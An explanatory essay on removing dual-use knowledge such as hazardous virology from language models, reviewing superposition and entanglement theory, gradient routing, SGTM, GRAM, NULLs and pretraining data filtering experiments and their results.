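Harmful and harmless virology presumably often turn up in the same texts. A network with too little room to separate them might therefore put them side by side or merge them. Removing one would then damage the other, even though a wider network would have kept them apart. So damage to an adjacent domain doesn't by itself show that the two subjects need the same knowledge.

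A shared component is a different matter. Let s, u and w be orthogonal unit vectors, where s stands for general knowledge of viruses, u for what only a weapon requires and w for what only a vaccine requires. The harmful and harmless bodies of knowledge are

h = (s + u)/√2
b = (s + w)/√2

The dot product of h and b is 1/2, so deleting h removes a quarter of b's squared length. The developer has other options, but each has a drawback.

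| Directions deleted | Squared length left in h | Squared length left in b |
|---|---|---|
| h | 0% | 75% |
| u | 50% | 100% |
| s | 50% | 50% |
| s and u | 0% | 50% |

Deleting only u spares the vaccine knowledge but leaves half of h, measured by squared length. The deletion is good enough if nobody can build the weapon without u or work out u from what remains. We can't tell from the 50% alone whether that is true, because squared length doesn't measure danger.

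Adding dimensions would remove the overlap between features in the pentagon, but it would not reduce the overlap between h and b, because that overlap comes from s.

The cause of an overlap can't be determined from its size. The independent features at 144 degrees in the pentagon lose 65.5%, far more than the 25% that b loses through its real connection with h. Ivanov and colleagues give a stylised example in which a network represents rock, paper and scissors as an equilateral triangle, because each beats one of the others and loses to the third. Deleting "rock" would also remove 25% of "paper" and 25% of "scissors". Training a wider network on the same data would be a more informative test. If the overlap shrinks, lack of room probably caused it.

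### Composition against superposition

Olah compares several ways that networks of on-off neurons can represent objects with one of four colours and one of four shapes. Suppose we want each network to forget red squares.

One design has 16 neurons, one for each coloured shape. Silencing the neuron for red squares affects no other coloured shape. Another design has eight neurons, four for colours and four for shapes. Silencing its "red" neuron to remove red squares also removes the other three red shapes. The developer could instead add a rule that blocks "red" and "square" only when they occur together, but a user could still ask about each separately.

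The most compact design has four neurons and represents each of the 16 objects with a different on/off pattern. Silencing any one neuron leaves each object with the same pattern as one other, so the network can no longer identify any object with certainty.

The eight-neuron design uses composition and the four-neuron design uses superposition. Both save neurons by sharing them. In composition, the damaged concepts share a meaning, since all of them are red, while in superposition the damage depends on an arbitrary code and could be avoided by a different code with more neurons. Unlike the other designs, composition can also handle new combinations, so a network with units for "green" and "triangle" could represent a green triangle even if it had never encountered one.

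Olah argues that the two strategies compete for space. There are 2ᵐ possible patterns of m neurons. If n features can occur in any combination, they need 2ⁿ patterns, so n can't exceed m. If only one feature occurs at a time, the network can represent 2ᵐ of them. Real features fall between these cases because they combine, but only a few at a time. The combinations that never occur leave patterns free for the network to store something else.

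This makes it awkward to fix both kinds of overlap at once. A developer who wanted to delete red squares cleanly might replace the colour and shape units with one unit for each coloured shape. But that would turn eight features into 16, which makes superposition more likely in a network of fixed width. Copying a shared component so that each use has its own copy has the same side effect.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

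The pentagon is a good arrangement for a network with very little room, but a network with plenty of room can still be badly organised. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) propose that this is common, which they call the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. A representation is fractured if the network has several separate mechanisms for what should be one concept, and entangled if things that should be independent affect each other. They give the example of an image generator in which the neurons that change hair colour also change the leaves in the background.

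Their main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Each picture came from a small network that took the position of a pixel and returned its colour. The site showed 15 pictures at a time, the visitor picked one or more, and an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks behind them to produce the next set. One line of pictures led to a skull. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train a network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull.

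The two networks produce practically identical pictures but differ internally. The skull's left-right symmetry appears in the early layers of the evolved network and persists, while in the trained network it appears only at the output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, whereas similar changes in the trained network distort the picture in meaningless ways.

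The difference between the networks remained when Kumar and colleagues looked at the trained network's main directions of variation and when they changed many weights at once in random directions. They did this to try to rule out the possibility that the trained network is equally orderly, but along unusual directions.

This is close to the fixed-data test, because the networks have the same architecture and give the same output for every input, which here means every pixel of the picture. It shows that networks can perform equally well and still be organised differently inside. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, a 2025 paper that builds on the hypothesis, argues more generally that two representations can be equivalent on all observed data and still respond differently to an intervention. Unlearning is an intervention, so a model's test scores beforehand may be a poor predictor of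 how well it will survive.

The evidence for language models is much weaker. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three attempts out of three, but got the same sum wrong every time with chickens, ducks and geese. Kumar and colleagues take this as a sign that it had separate procedures for adding, though such errors could have other causes. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, and they concede that it might have learned one general procedure or simply covered more cases. Even in the picture experiments, they analysed only three pictures in depth, and changing a weight to see what happens is very different from removing a body of knowledge.

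Kumar and colleagues think the order of learning matters, not just gradient descent, because symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors long before anything like a skull did. They cite a 2011 experiment in which the same kind of evolutionary algorithm produced more bloated networks when it had a fixed picture to aim for. The real problem may therefore be the fixed target, which language models also have because they are trained to predict the next token.

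Fracture would both hinder and help unlearning. An update that destroys one copy of some harmful knowledge may miss the others, so the model would seem to have lost the knowledge but still answer correctly when asked in a different context. But a model with separate copies of general virology for vaccines and for weapons could lose the weapons copy and keep the other. A network that Kumar and colleagues would consider well organised has only one copy of s. Such a network would be easier to edit only if u also had its own direction.

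Kumar and colleagues suggest that superposition is a likely consequence of fracture and entanglement. This seems doubtful as a general account, because the toy models use superposition even when their arrangement is the best possible for their size. Extra width should reduce superposition, but there is no obvious reason it should repair a fractured network.

### Other causes of polysemantic neurons

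A neuron that responds to several unrelated things, like the one for citations, HTTP requests and Korean text, is polysemantic. Such neurons can arise without superposition, though people often treat them as evidence of it.

The simplest alternative is rotation. Suppose two features point along the diagonals between the axes of two neurons. Both neurons respond to both features, but the features are orthogonal, so a developer could delete either one without damaging the other. Editing one neuron at a time would damage both. This is why Shi and colleagues define superposition by the directions of features rather than by what neurons respond to.

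Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, list further causes of polysemanticity. Features can share a neuron by accident, for example through regularisation, which penalises a network during training for large weights or activations. A network may also spread a feature over several neurons to protect it from noise. Neither requires a shortage of room. Some neurons may only seem polysemantic because a word has several meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) observes that the inputs which activate such neurons sometimes share a word form. A neuron that responds to both rivers and finance, for example, might simply respond to the word "bank".

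Findings from the toy models also may not carry over to larger networks. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples (inputs with small changes designed to cause errors) as superposition increased. If superposition were the main cause of this weakness in larger networks, training them to resist such attacks should reduce superposition. Bereska and colleagues tested this on image classifiers and found that the training sometimes increased the number of features per neuron while making the networks more robust. Collateral damage from unlearning might also depend on superposition less than the geometry suggests. The experiment with six differently entangled Wikipedia models tests that link more directly.

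### What separate directions would cost

Superposition is easy to remove from a toy model. Elhage and colleagues say a penalty on large activations is enough, but the network then predicts less accurately because it drops the less important features. A network without superposition would have to be wider to perform equally well.

How much wider depends on how rare the features are. Elhage and colleagues adapt a result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. It implies that storing n features takes at least roughly n·p·log(1/p) dimensions, where p is the probability that a feature is present. If we ignore constant factors, this allows about seven features per dimension when p is 5% and about 145 when p is 0.1%. The details of a dangerous procedure are probably rare in ordinary text, so a network that stores them may well pack them very tightly.

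Such figures cover only storing features, but a network also has to compute with them. Adler and Shavit (2024) prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that, for a broad class of tasks such as checking which pairs of features are present together, computing k features takes at least about √(k log k) neurons, while storing them can take as few as log k. For a million features, again ignoring constants, that is about 4,000 neurons rather than about 20. A large space therefore fits far more nearly orthogonal directions than the number of features a network can use. Still, 4,000 neurons for a million features is far fewer than one neuron per feature.

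In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) construct networks of width d that can, in theory, imitate sparse logical circuits of width about d^1.5. A network 1,000 neurons wide could then imitate a circuit about 32,000 wide, so giving every feature its own neuron would make each layer about 30 times wider.

Adler and Shavit also prove that computing k features in superposition takes at least about k log k parameters, so superposition can't save parameters as dramatically as it saves neurons. A dedicated neuron that checks whether two given features are both present needs only two incoming weights and an offset. A million such neurons would need about three million parameters, which is no more than the superposed version requires. In principle, a network with separate features could have many more neurons without having many more parameters,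 as long as each neuron had few connections. But it is difficult to find the right connections during training and to run such a network efficiently.

Elhage and colleagues consider mixture-of-experts models a possible step in this direction. These models divide their neurons into blocks and use only a few blocks for each token, so neurons specialised in German don't have to run on French text. Adding neurons then takes little extra computation, so Elhage and colleagues expect such models to have less superposition, but they say it is unclear how far the approach can go.

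The overlap between unrelated features therefore depends on the network, and removing it mostly requires a wider one. The same is true of related features that a narrow network has merged. If harmful and harmless knowledge share a component, however, extra width alone won't separate them. The developer needs a network that either gives the specifically harmful part its own direction or learns and stores the shared part twice. The first option helps only if the harm can't be done without that part.

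## Experiments that reorganise the network on the same data

A developer can control which parameters each training text may change, although nobody can place a fact in a network by hand. Since 2024, several groups have used this control to build networks that keep one subject separate from the rest. Their experiments are therefore directly relevant to the fixed-data test.

### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, any passage can change any parameter. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed a way to restrict this. The network still uses all its parameters to predict each token, but the update that follows passes through a mask, which depends on the text. In simplified form, the update to parameter θᵢ after passage x is

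θᵢ ← θᵢ − η · mᵢ(x) · ∂L(x)/∂θᵢ

Here L is the loss, η is the step size, and mᵢ(x) is 1 if this kind of text may change the parameter and 0 if it may not. If biology passages may change only a small group of parameters, whatever the network learns from those passages has to be stored in that group. After training, the developer sets the group to zero.

A developer with perfect labels could get much the same result by leaving out the biology passages, so gradient routing is more interesting when some labels are missing. Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter model in which learning to predict the token "California" could affect only one dimension of the activations in most layers. The tokens that aligned most closely with this dimension also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had routed only "California".

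They call this effect absorption and explain it in three steps. Routed text first gives the chosen part of the network features that are useful for a broader subject. These features then help to predict related unlabelled text, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to correct. As a result, the rest of the network doesn't learn the same features. Similarly, if one member of a quiz team always answers the football questions, the others have little reason to learn about football.

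This works only if the specialised part helps predict the unlabelled text. An older design, DEMix, sends each passage to just one block of neurons, and Cloud and colleagues found no absorption in it.

Their largest test, on a model with 700 million parameters, gave a less clear result. They routed 20 virology tokens, including "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers and then deleted those neurons. The deletion raised the loss by 1.69 on the hazardous-biology forget set from WMDP, but by 1.94 on general web text. The increase was larger on biology than on web text only after 32 steps of repair training on web text and a brief retraining on two of the biology texts. The loss was then 0.18 above its original value on biology and 0.03 above it on web text.

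### A stricter version, tested on Wikipedia

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a variant called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). In each layer, it reserves a few neurons and one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) for the subject the developer wants to remove. These are the rules for biology:

| Text | Parameters that predict it | Parameters that it changes |
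|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Only the biology parameters |
| Labelled as something else | All except the biology parameters | All except the biology parameters |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The training in the middle row prepares the network to work without the biology parameters, which the developer will set to zero at the end. The masks in the older method also block part of the signal that earlier layers learn from. SGTM instead computes every gradient as usual and discards the unwanted ones just before the update. When Shilov and colleagues compared the two methods, SGTM removed more knowledge of the forget set and did less damage to performance on the retain set.

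A model can still store what it learns from unlabelled text in parameters that won't be deleted. To measure this, researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the Spanish parameters, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. That is about 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish text, a share called the leakage. For data filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because an ordinary model learns from every passage the filter misses. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. But English and Spanish have few words in common, so they are easier to separate than biology and medicine.

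Shilov and colleagues also looked for absorption inside a finished model by measuring the updates that text would cause without any masks. Spanish text produced much larger updates to the Spanish parameters than English text did, as the theory predicts. But the other parameters received updates of similar size from both languages. So the size of the updates can't fully explain why so little Spanish leaked, and their direction probably matters too.

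For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues used SGTM to train a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, where biology articles make up 3.7% of the text. They compared it with two models trained on filtered data. One filter removed the biology articles, and the other also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of general performance, the SGTM model was worse at biology than either filtered model. Its performance on the other three subjects fell between theirs. Apparently, it had learned medicine from the medical articles, while much of the biology in those articles was stored in the parameters that the researchers later deleted. The separation was equivalent to losing 5 or 6% of the training compute.

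The model trained on everything except biology articles predicted the adjacent domains worse than an unfiltered model did, which supports the dual-use explanation. This model had not undergone unlearning, so an imprecise update can't be the cause. Models evidently learn something useful about medicine and chemistry from biology articles.

The removal was also hard to reverse. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model. This took 13 million tokens of biology for the RMU model, 85 million for the model trained without biology articles, and 92 million for both the SGTM model and the more strictly filtered one. The original training text contained about 137 million tokens of biology in total. SGTM's slightly weaker general performance may explain part of its resistance. When they started from a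 less fully trained filtered model with the same general loss as the SGTM model, SGTM's advantage over filtering only the biology articles disappeared in the later stages of fine-tuning.

### Six models, one training text

These results show that a network can store biology knowledge in separate parameters and that deleting those parameters then works well, but not whether an ordinary unlearning method would do less damage in such a network. Wybitul and colleagues used SGTM to test this.

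Wybitul and colleagues trained six models on Wikipedia, each with 254 million parameters, using SGTM for 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the training steps. They put the SGTM steps last because even a few scattered through training would have separated the subjects considerably through absorption. They then left the biology parameters in place and gave the unlearning methods no information about them.

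They first checked that the training had worked. For each passage in a sample, they averaged the final layer's activations over all tokens, which gave one point per passage and a cloud of points for each domain. They compared the clouds in three ways:

- The variance entanglement score compares the spread within the clouds with the distance between them.
- Maximum mean discrepancy compares the clouds' average positions after a transformation that makes differences in shape count too.
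- The sliced Wasserstein distance measures how far the points of one cloud would have to move to match the other, averaged over many random directions.

On all three measures, biology moved away from the retain set as the share of SGTM grew, with the largest change between 40 and 60%. Biology also moved away from the adjacent domains (medicine, chemistry and the environment), about two-thirds as much. The adjacent domains and the retain set, which SGTM treated alike, moved apart a quarter to a third as much as biology and the retain set did.

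Wybitul and colleagues then ran three unlearning methods on every model. Weighted gradient ascent raises the loss on biology, mainly on tokens the model predicts confidently, and trains normally on the retain set. Weight divergence regularisation also trains on the retain set, but pushes the parameters away from their original values without using any biology text. The third method was RMU. None of the three methods trained on the adjacent domains. The table compares the damage at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, meaning the probability of the correct token had fallen by about a third on average.

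| Method | Damage to the retain set in the most entangled model, compared with the least entangled | Damage to adjacent domains |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times as much | About 4 times as much |
| Weight divergence regularisation | About 1.3 times as much, with overlapping error ranges | Same order, with overlapping error ranges |
| RMU | About 4 times as much | No clear order |

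Since the text and the methods were the same for all six models, dual-use overlap can't explain these differences. Under two of the methods, a better organised network avoided about three-quarters of the damage to the retain set, so by the fixed-data test, that part of the damage was due to the network.

About three-quarters of the damage that weighted gradient ascent did to adjacent domains was also avoidable. This is more surprising, because medicine and chemistry share facts with biology, so the damage seemed likely to come from those shared facts. The remaining quarter could come from shared facts or from entanglement that SGTM failed to remove, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

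The evidence is weaker for the other two methods. Weight divergence regularisation isn't targeted at biology, which may be why the arrangement of the network made less difference. RMU did only about a hundredth as much damage as weight divergence regularisation, so its fourfold difference is between two very small numbers. The models also form two clusters, one with up to 40% SGTM and one with at least 60%, so the results change less gradually than the six percentages do. Under RMU, even the 20% model did about as well as the more separated cluster.

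Wybitul and colleagues warn that they couldn't change entanglement alone. The most obvious other change is in localisation, the concentration of a subject in a small part of the network, which SGTM was originally designed to produce. An unlearning update might do less damage simply because the biology is all in one place. Localisation is also a property of the network, so this explanation doesn't support the view that the damage was unavoidable. But it leaves developers unsure which property to aim for.

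The models also weren't equally good before unlearning, so Wybitul and colleagues measure each loss relative to its starting value. But biology text could change only a small part of the network during the SGTM steps, so the most separated models may have had less biology to forget. If so, the same rise in loss might not mean the same amount of forgetting.

### Removable modules

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended gradient routing to several subjects at once and to much larger models. They developed their method, called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), at the technology company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. GRAM adds a small block of extra neurons, a module, to each layer for every subject that a developer may want to switch off. The output of the layer's neurons is then

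h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂·E₂(h_in) + … + m_N·E_N(h_in)

where E₁ is the general-purpose core, E₂ to E_N are the modules, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off.

During training, the core and the virology module predict virology text together. Every update on this text changes the module, but only some (half in the main experiment) also change the core. Every update on general text changes the core. For a fifth of the general text, a randomly chosen module is also switched on and updated, so that the core learns to work with or without modules.

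Roland and colleagues score their models by compute ratio. They plot how the loss of an ordinary model, the baseline, falls during training, and find the point at which the baseline was as good as the model they want to score. If L(s) is the baseline's loss after s steps, ℓ is the other model's final loss and ℓ₀ is the baseline's final loss, then

compute ratio = L⁻¹(ℓ) / L⁻¹(ℓ₀)

A model with a ratio of 0.5 predicts a subject as well as the baseline did halfway through training. Its loss may be only slightly higher than the baseline's final loss, because loss falls slowly. If loss were proportional to s^−0.1, for example, the model's loss would be 7% higher.

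In the first test, Roland and colleagues trained models of 26 million parameters on children's stories covering 48 topics, four of which had a module each. They compared GRAM with three alternatives. For data filtering, they trained a separate model for each choice of topics. For LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, they trained a model on the general stories, froze it, and trained a small set of added weights (an adapter) on each topic. The third, MaxEnt, is an unlearning method that makes an ordinary trained model's predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible. The last column of the table gives the scores after brief fine-tuning on the removed topics.

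| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Even the filtered models scored 0.78 on topics they had never trained on, presumably because stories about aliens are mostly like other stories. GRAM's results were very close to those of filtering in every column. MaxEnt removed less, and nearly all of what it removed came back.

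On the same stories, keeping topic knowledge out of the core also made the model perform worse. Roland and colleagues varied how often text on the four topics could change the core. When it never could, the model scored 0.90 on general stories and 0.88 on kept topics. When it always could, these scores rose to 0.97 and 1.04, but the score on removed topics also rose, from 0.69 to 0.89, and reached 0.97 after relearning. Letting knowledge spread into the core improves all of these scores, but that knowledge then remains when the developer deletes a module.

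### Virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics

In the main test, Roland and colleagues trained models of 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens in each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. The general text included scientific papers in the same format as the specialised ones, so that the scores would reflect knowledge of a subject rather than familiarity with the format.

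GRAM and LoRA again came close to data filtering on general text, kept subjects and removed subjects, with a fifth of the training compute that filtering used. Roland and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on about half a million tokens from each removed subject, only 1.3% of the text on that subject in the original training. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as the filtered models, but fine-tuning undid most of MaxEnt's removal. The researchers expect that an attacker with much more data or computing power could partly restore the missing knowledge even in a filtered model.

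This comparison with MaxEnt is less informative about causes than the experiment with six Wikipedia models. GRAM changes both the network and the method of removal, so we can't tell how much of its advantage comes from each.

GRAM was as good at virology with all four modules on as with the virology module alone, but adding LoRA's adapters together made the model worse at every subject. One GRAM model can therefore serve as 16 different models, because each of the four subjects can be on or off. The difference between GRAM and LoRA seems to come from which text trained which parameters, and when, rather than from the kind of module. In a smaller experiment, Roland and colleagues built GRAM's modules as LoRA adapters and LoRA's adapters as blocks of neurons, and the scores hardly changed.

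GRAM also did better when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues randomly removed half the labels from the training text of 400-million-parameter models. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled half as general text, while GRAM kept all its modules on for that half and let the text update the whole network. After removal, GRAM's compute ratio on the four subjects was 0.60, against 0.85 for both alternatives, and it lost little on general text (0.96 against 0.99). This is much the same absorption effect as in the earlier experiments, although Roland and colleagues had to make the modules considerably smaller to get good results. A real classifier would probably miss some kinds of document more than others, rather than at random, and they list such errors as a question for future research.

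### Larger models

Roland and colleagues repeated the test at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with more training text for the larger models. Each time, they kept virology and removed the other three subjects. As the models grew, GRAM, LoRA and filtering all fell further behind the baseline on the removed subjects and recovered less after fine-tuning. This may be because small models improve mostly by learning general language, which they can learn from any text, while larger ones learn more that is specific to a subject.

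This trend is easy to overinterpret. The baseline also improves with size, and Roland and colleagues point out that the larger models are still better in absolute terms at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. The fine-tuning sample also stayed the same size, so it became a steadily smaller fraction of the training text.

At 5 billion parameters, GRAM's score on virology, the subject it was supposed to keep, rose well above the trend. Roland and colleagues attribute this to a change in how they added up the gradients from different batches of text. In the smaller models, gradients from general text had mixed with the modules' gradients and weakened what the modules learned, so the researchers had compensated by training more often on the specialised text. At 5 billion parameters, they prevented the mixing but kept the extra training. They also trained each method only once at the two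 largest sizes, so those results are less certain.

### Six million separate sources

GRAM needs a module for every subject, so it is practical for only a limited number of subjects. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a related design, NULLs, that can remove any one of millions of documents. In the main model, each layer has 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 others, called sinks. Each Wikipedia article uses all the shared neurons and its own set of 100 sinks, chosen by a random-number generator seeded with the article's title. On average, two articles have only about one sink per layer in common.

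Unlike GRAM, NULLs lets all text change the shared neurons, and it relies on interference to keep facts from single articles out of them. When a fact appears in only one article, updates from every other article interfere with it in the shared neurons, but there is far less interference in the article's own sinks. The sinks learn the fact first, which leaves the shared neurons with no error left to correct. Facts that appear in many articles collect in the shared neurons. To forget an article, the developer turns off its sinks.

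Ghosal and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on about six million articles and compared it with a model retrained without the articles they wanted to remove. They sorted the facts in those articles into three groups. Shared facts also appear in other articles. Unique and inferred facts each appear in only one article, but the retrained model gets the unique facts wrong and the inferred facts right. Turning off an article's sinks removed the unique facts and left the shared and inferred ones, just as retraining did. Two standard unlearning methods, gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation, damaged facts from related articles about as fast as they removed those from the target article.

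This experiment comes closer than any other described here to separating what is specific to a text from what it shares with other texts. Such a separation has limits, because a model can work out the inferred facts from general knowledge or a similar article, regardless of how it stores them.

In another test, Ghosal and colleagues removed the seven Harry Potter books from a model that had trained on them alongside general web text. When they fine-tuned the model on part of the books, it relearned at the same rate as a model that had never trained on them. Fewer than ten steps of fine-tuning undid unlearning by negative preference optimisation. NULLs also did about as well as an ordinary model on four general benchmarks. The main drawback is that developers must decide before training what counts as a single source. That works better for a single article than for weapons knowledge, because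 someone would first have to find the many sources that contain it.

### Weapons and vaccines within virology

GRAM and SGTM remove whole subjects. GRAM's virology module learns from papers about vaccines as well as papers about what makes a virus dangerous, so deleting it removes both kinds of knowledge. Cloud and colleagues included "vaccine" and "antibodies" among the tokens they routed for removal. These experiments are good evidence that a model can lose virology and keep most of its other knowledge, but they don't show whether it can lose knowledge useful for weapons while keeping knowledge about vaccines.

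A developer could attempt this by routing only the most hazardous papers to a module. The core would learn general virology from all the other papers, and the module would ideally learn only what the hazardous papers add. In the earlier example with three directions, the core would hold s and w, and the module would hold u. The networks in NULLs sorted shared and specific facts in much this way without labels for individual facts, which makes this approach seem possible. But experts would have to decide which papers are hazardous, and removing the module would achieve little if a user could work out u from the rest.

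The scores are another weakness, because Roland and colleagues measure how well a model predicts the next token of a virology paper, which is only loosely related to how much it could help someone make a virus. They show that deleting a module raises the loss mostly on technical terms such as "latency" and "fission" and barely affects ordinary words, but only in three sentences they chose as illustrations. The Wikipedia models in the SGTM experiments were too small to give meaningful results on tests of dangerous knowledge such as WMDP. It is also unclear whether the separation would survive the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

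Anthropic says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models and may never do so. It also concedes that some dual-use capabilities may be too "entangled" with general knowledge for any method to remove them cleanly. Cloud and colleagues similarly expect gradient routing to reduce the damage from removing a capability, but not always to eliminate it. Because gradient routing lets a developer influence how a network stores knowledge from the first step of training, "entangled" must refer at least partly to the knowledge itself, and not only to how an ordinary network stores it.

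## Experiments that leave harmful material out of training

GRAM, SGTM and NULLs all train on the material that a developer wants to remove, and confine much of it to parameters that the developer can switch off. With data filtering, the developer takes the material out first and trains a model from scratch on the remaining text. This is exact unlearning, because the model is never trained on the material. Even a few filtered models make a useful comparison.

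A model trained on filtered data has no stored copy of the removed text, so nobody has to cut it out later and risk damaging what is stored alongside it. If the filtered model is worse at harmless biology than an unfiltered one, either the filter removed harmless documents by mistake or the harmful documents also taught something harmless. The filtered model can still answer dangerous questions only if the filter missed some documents or the answers follow from text that it let through. So if a model edited to unlearn the same material loses more harmless knowledge than the filtered model, the extra loss comes from the editing.

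Filtering changes the training text, so the comparison isn't the fixed-data test. It also doesn't show the smallest possible loss, because removing a paper removes its harmless paragraphs too, and a better method might have kept them.

### A language model without the hazardous papers

Companies seldom publish such comparisons. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, calls them "incredibly secretive" about training, although OpenAI has disclosed that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of one model's training data. EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a large experiment in public, which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) describe in detail in *Deep Ignorance*.

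Their filter has two stages. To build the first, they had a language model extract 6,178 technical terms from about 15,000 papers that the makers of WMDP had marked as hazardous. This stage flags any document that contains at least two of the terms. In the second stage, a small classifier estimates how likely each flagged document is to contain hazardous knowledge. A page that tells people to cover their mouths when they cough may mention pathogens, but the classifier should let it through.

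O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text that included many scientific papers. The strong filter used only the word list and removed 8.4% of the web documents and 9.4% of the later documents. The weak filter treated the web text the same way but added the classifier for the later documents and removed 5% of them. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, and filtering increased the computation by less than 1%.

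The researchers also had to fix the test, because always picking the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right. They dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a cloze version, which never shows the model the options together and takes the option it gives the highest probability as its answer. Random guessing would score 25% on either version.

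| Model | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, cloze | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models do about as well as guessing on the cloze test, but on multiple choice they keep at least half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Some of that remaining advantage may still be test-taking skill, and a model that knows ordinary biology can probably rule out some wrong answers without any hazardous knowledge. The weak filter's higher general average isn't good evidence that filtering helps, because nearly all of the gain comes from one test of predicting the last word of a passage.

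### Harmless biology

O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge of harmless biology with high-school and college questions, and they describe the effects of filtering on general tests as minor. But they left virology and medical genetics out of the biology score because those subjects overlap too much with WMDP. This is a sensible way to keep the two scores apart, but it omits the harmless subjects most likely to suffer from filtering.

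Filtering also removes some harmless documents. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the word list caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Even the weak filter removed a review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease, a study of blood cells from hepatitis B patients, and a news story about oil prices during the Covid pandemic. Removing the oil story was plainly a mistake. The hepatitis study is harder to judge, because methods for studying one virus may work on another.

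Anthropic measured the effect on neighbouring subjects more directly in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used a classifier to score documents for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models with different cut-off scores. When the filter was too aggressive, performance fell mainly in harmless chemistry and biology. Dual-use overlap could explain this, but so could a classifier that mistakes harmless chemistry for dangerous chemistry.

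At the researchers' preferred cut-off, no score on a harmless test fell significantly. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which they report as a 33% reduction because the original accuracy was only 8.7 points above guessing. Two-thirds of that margin remained, so the experiment shows that a mild filter can barely affect harmless abilities, but it provides much less evidence about the effect of a thorough one.

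Chen and colleagues also found that harmful documents are hard to identify. Of the classifiers they tried, a prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on artificial test documents. But when they used it to double-check documents flagged by a smaller classifier, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

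### Filtering single tokens

A web page about farming may contain two sentences on a dangerous microbe. A document filter must either discard the whole page, losing the farming information, or keep it all, including those two sentences. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English pages, learned some basic French from stray phrases in those pages. They therefore tried filtering individual tokens.

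The researchers used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and biology as the related knowledge the model should keep. To label medical tokens, they used a tool that breaks a language model's activations into interpretable features and found about 600 features related to medicine. They marked tokens that strongly activated at least two of these features, along with neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. They then trained a small classifier to reproduce these labels using little compute. The classifier reads the text on both sides of each token because a word like "virus" may refer to medicine or computer security.

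Rathi and Radford compared two ways of using the labels. Loss masking keeps the medical tokens in the network's input but never trains it to predict them. Removal replaces them with a meaningless placeholder. They also trained a series of 521-million-parameter models with filters that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did. Some of the biology lost to document filtering is therefore separable from medicine and is lost only because it appears in the same documents.

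Token filtering also removed medical knowledge more thoroughly than document filtering. By their estimate, an ordinary model needs only about 1/7,000 of the training compute to predict medical text as well as their largest token-filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters. For document filtering, the figure is about 1/30. As with GRAM's compute ratios, these fractions make a modest difference in loss look enormous. The exam results are easier to interpret. The filtered models scored close to guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, and one model wrote that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria".

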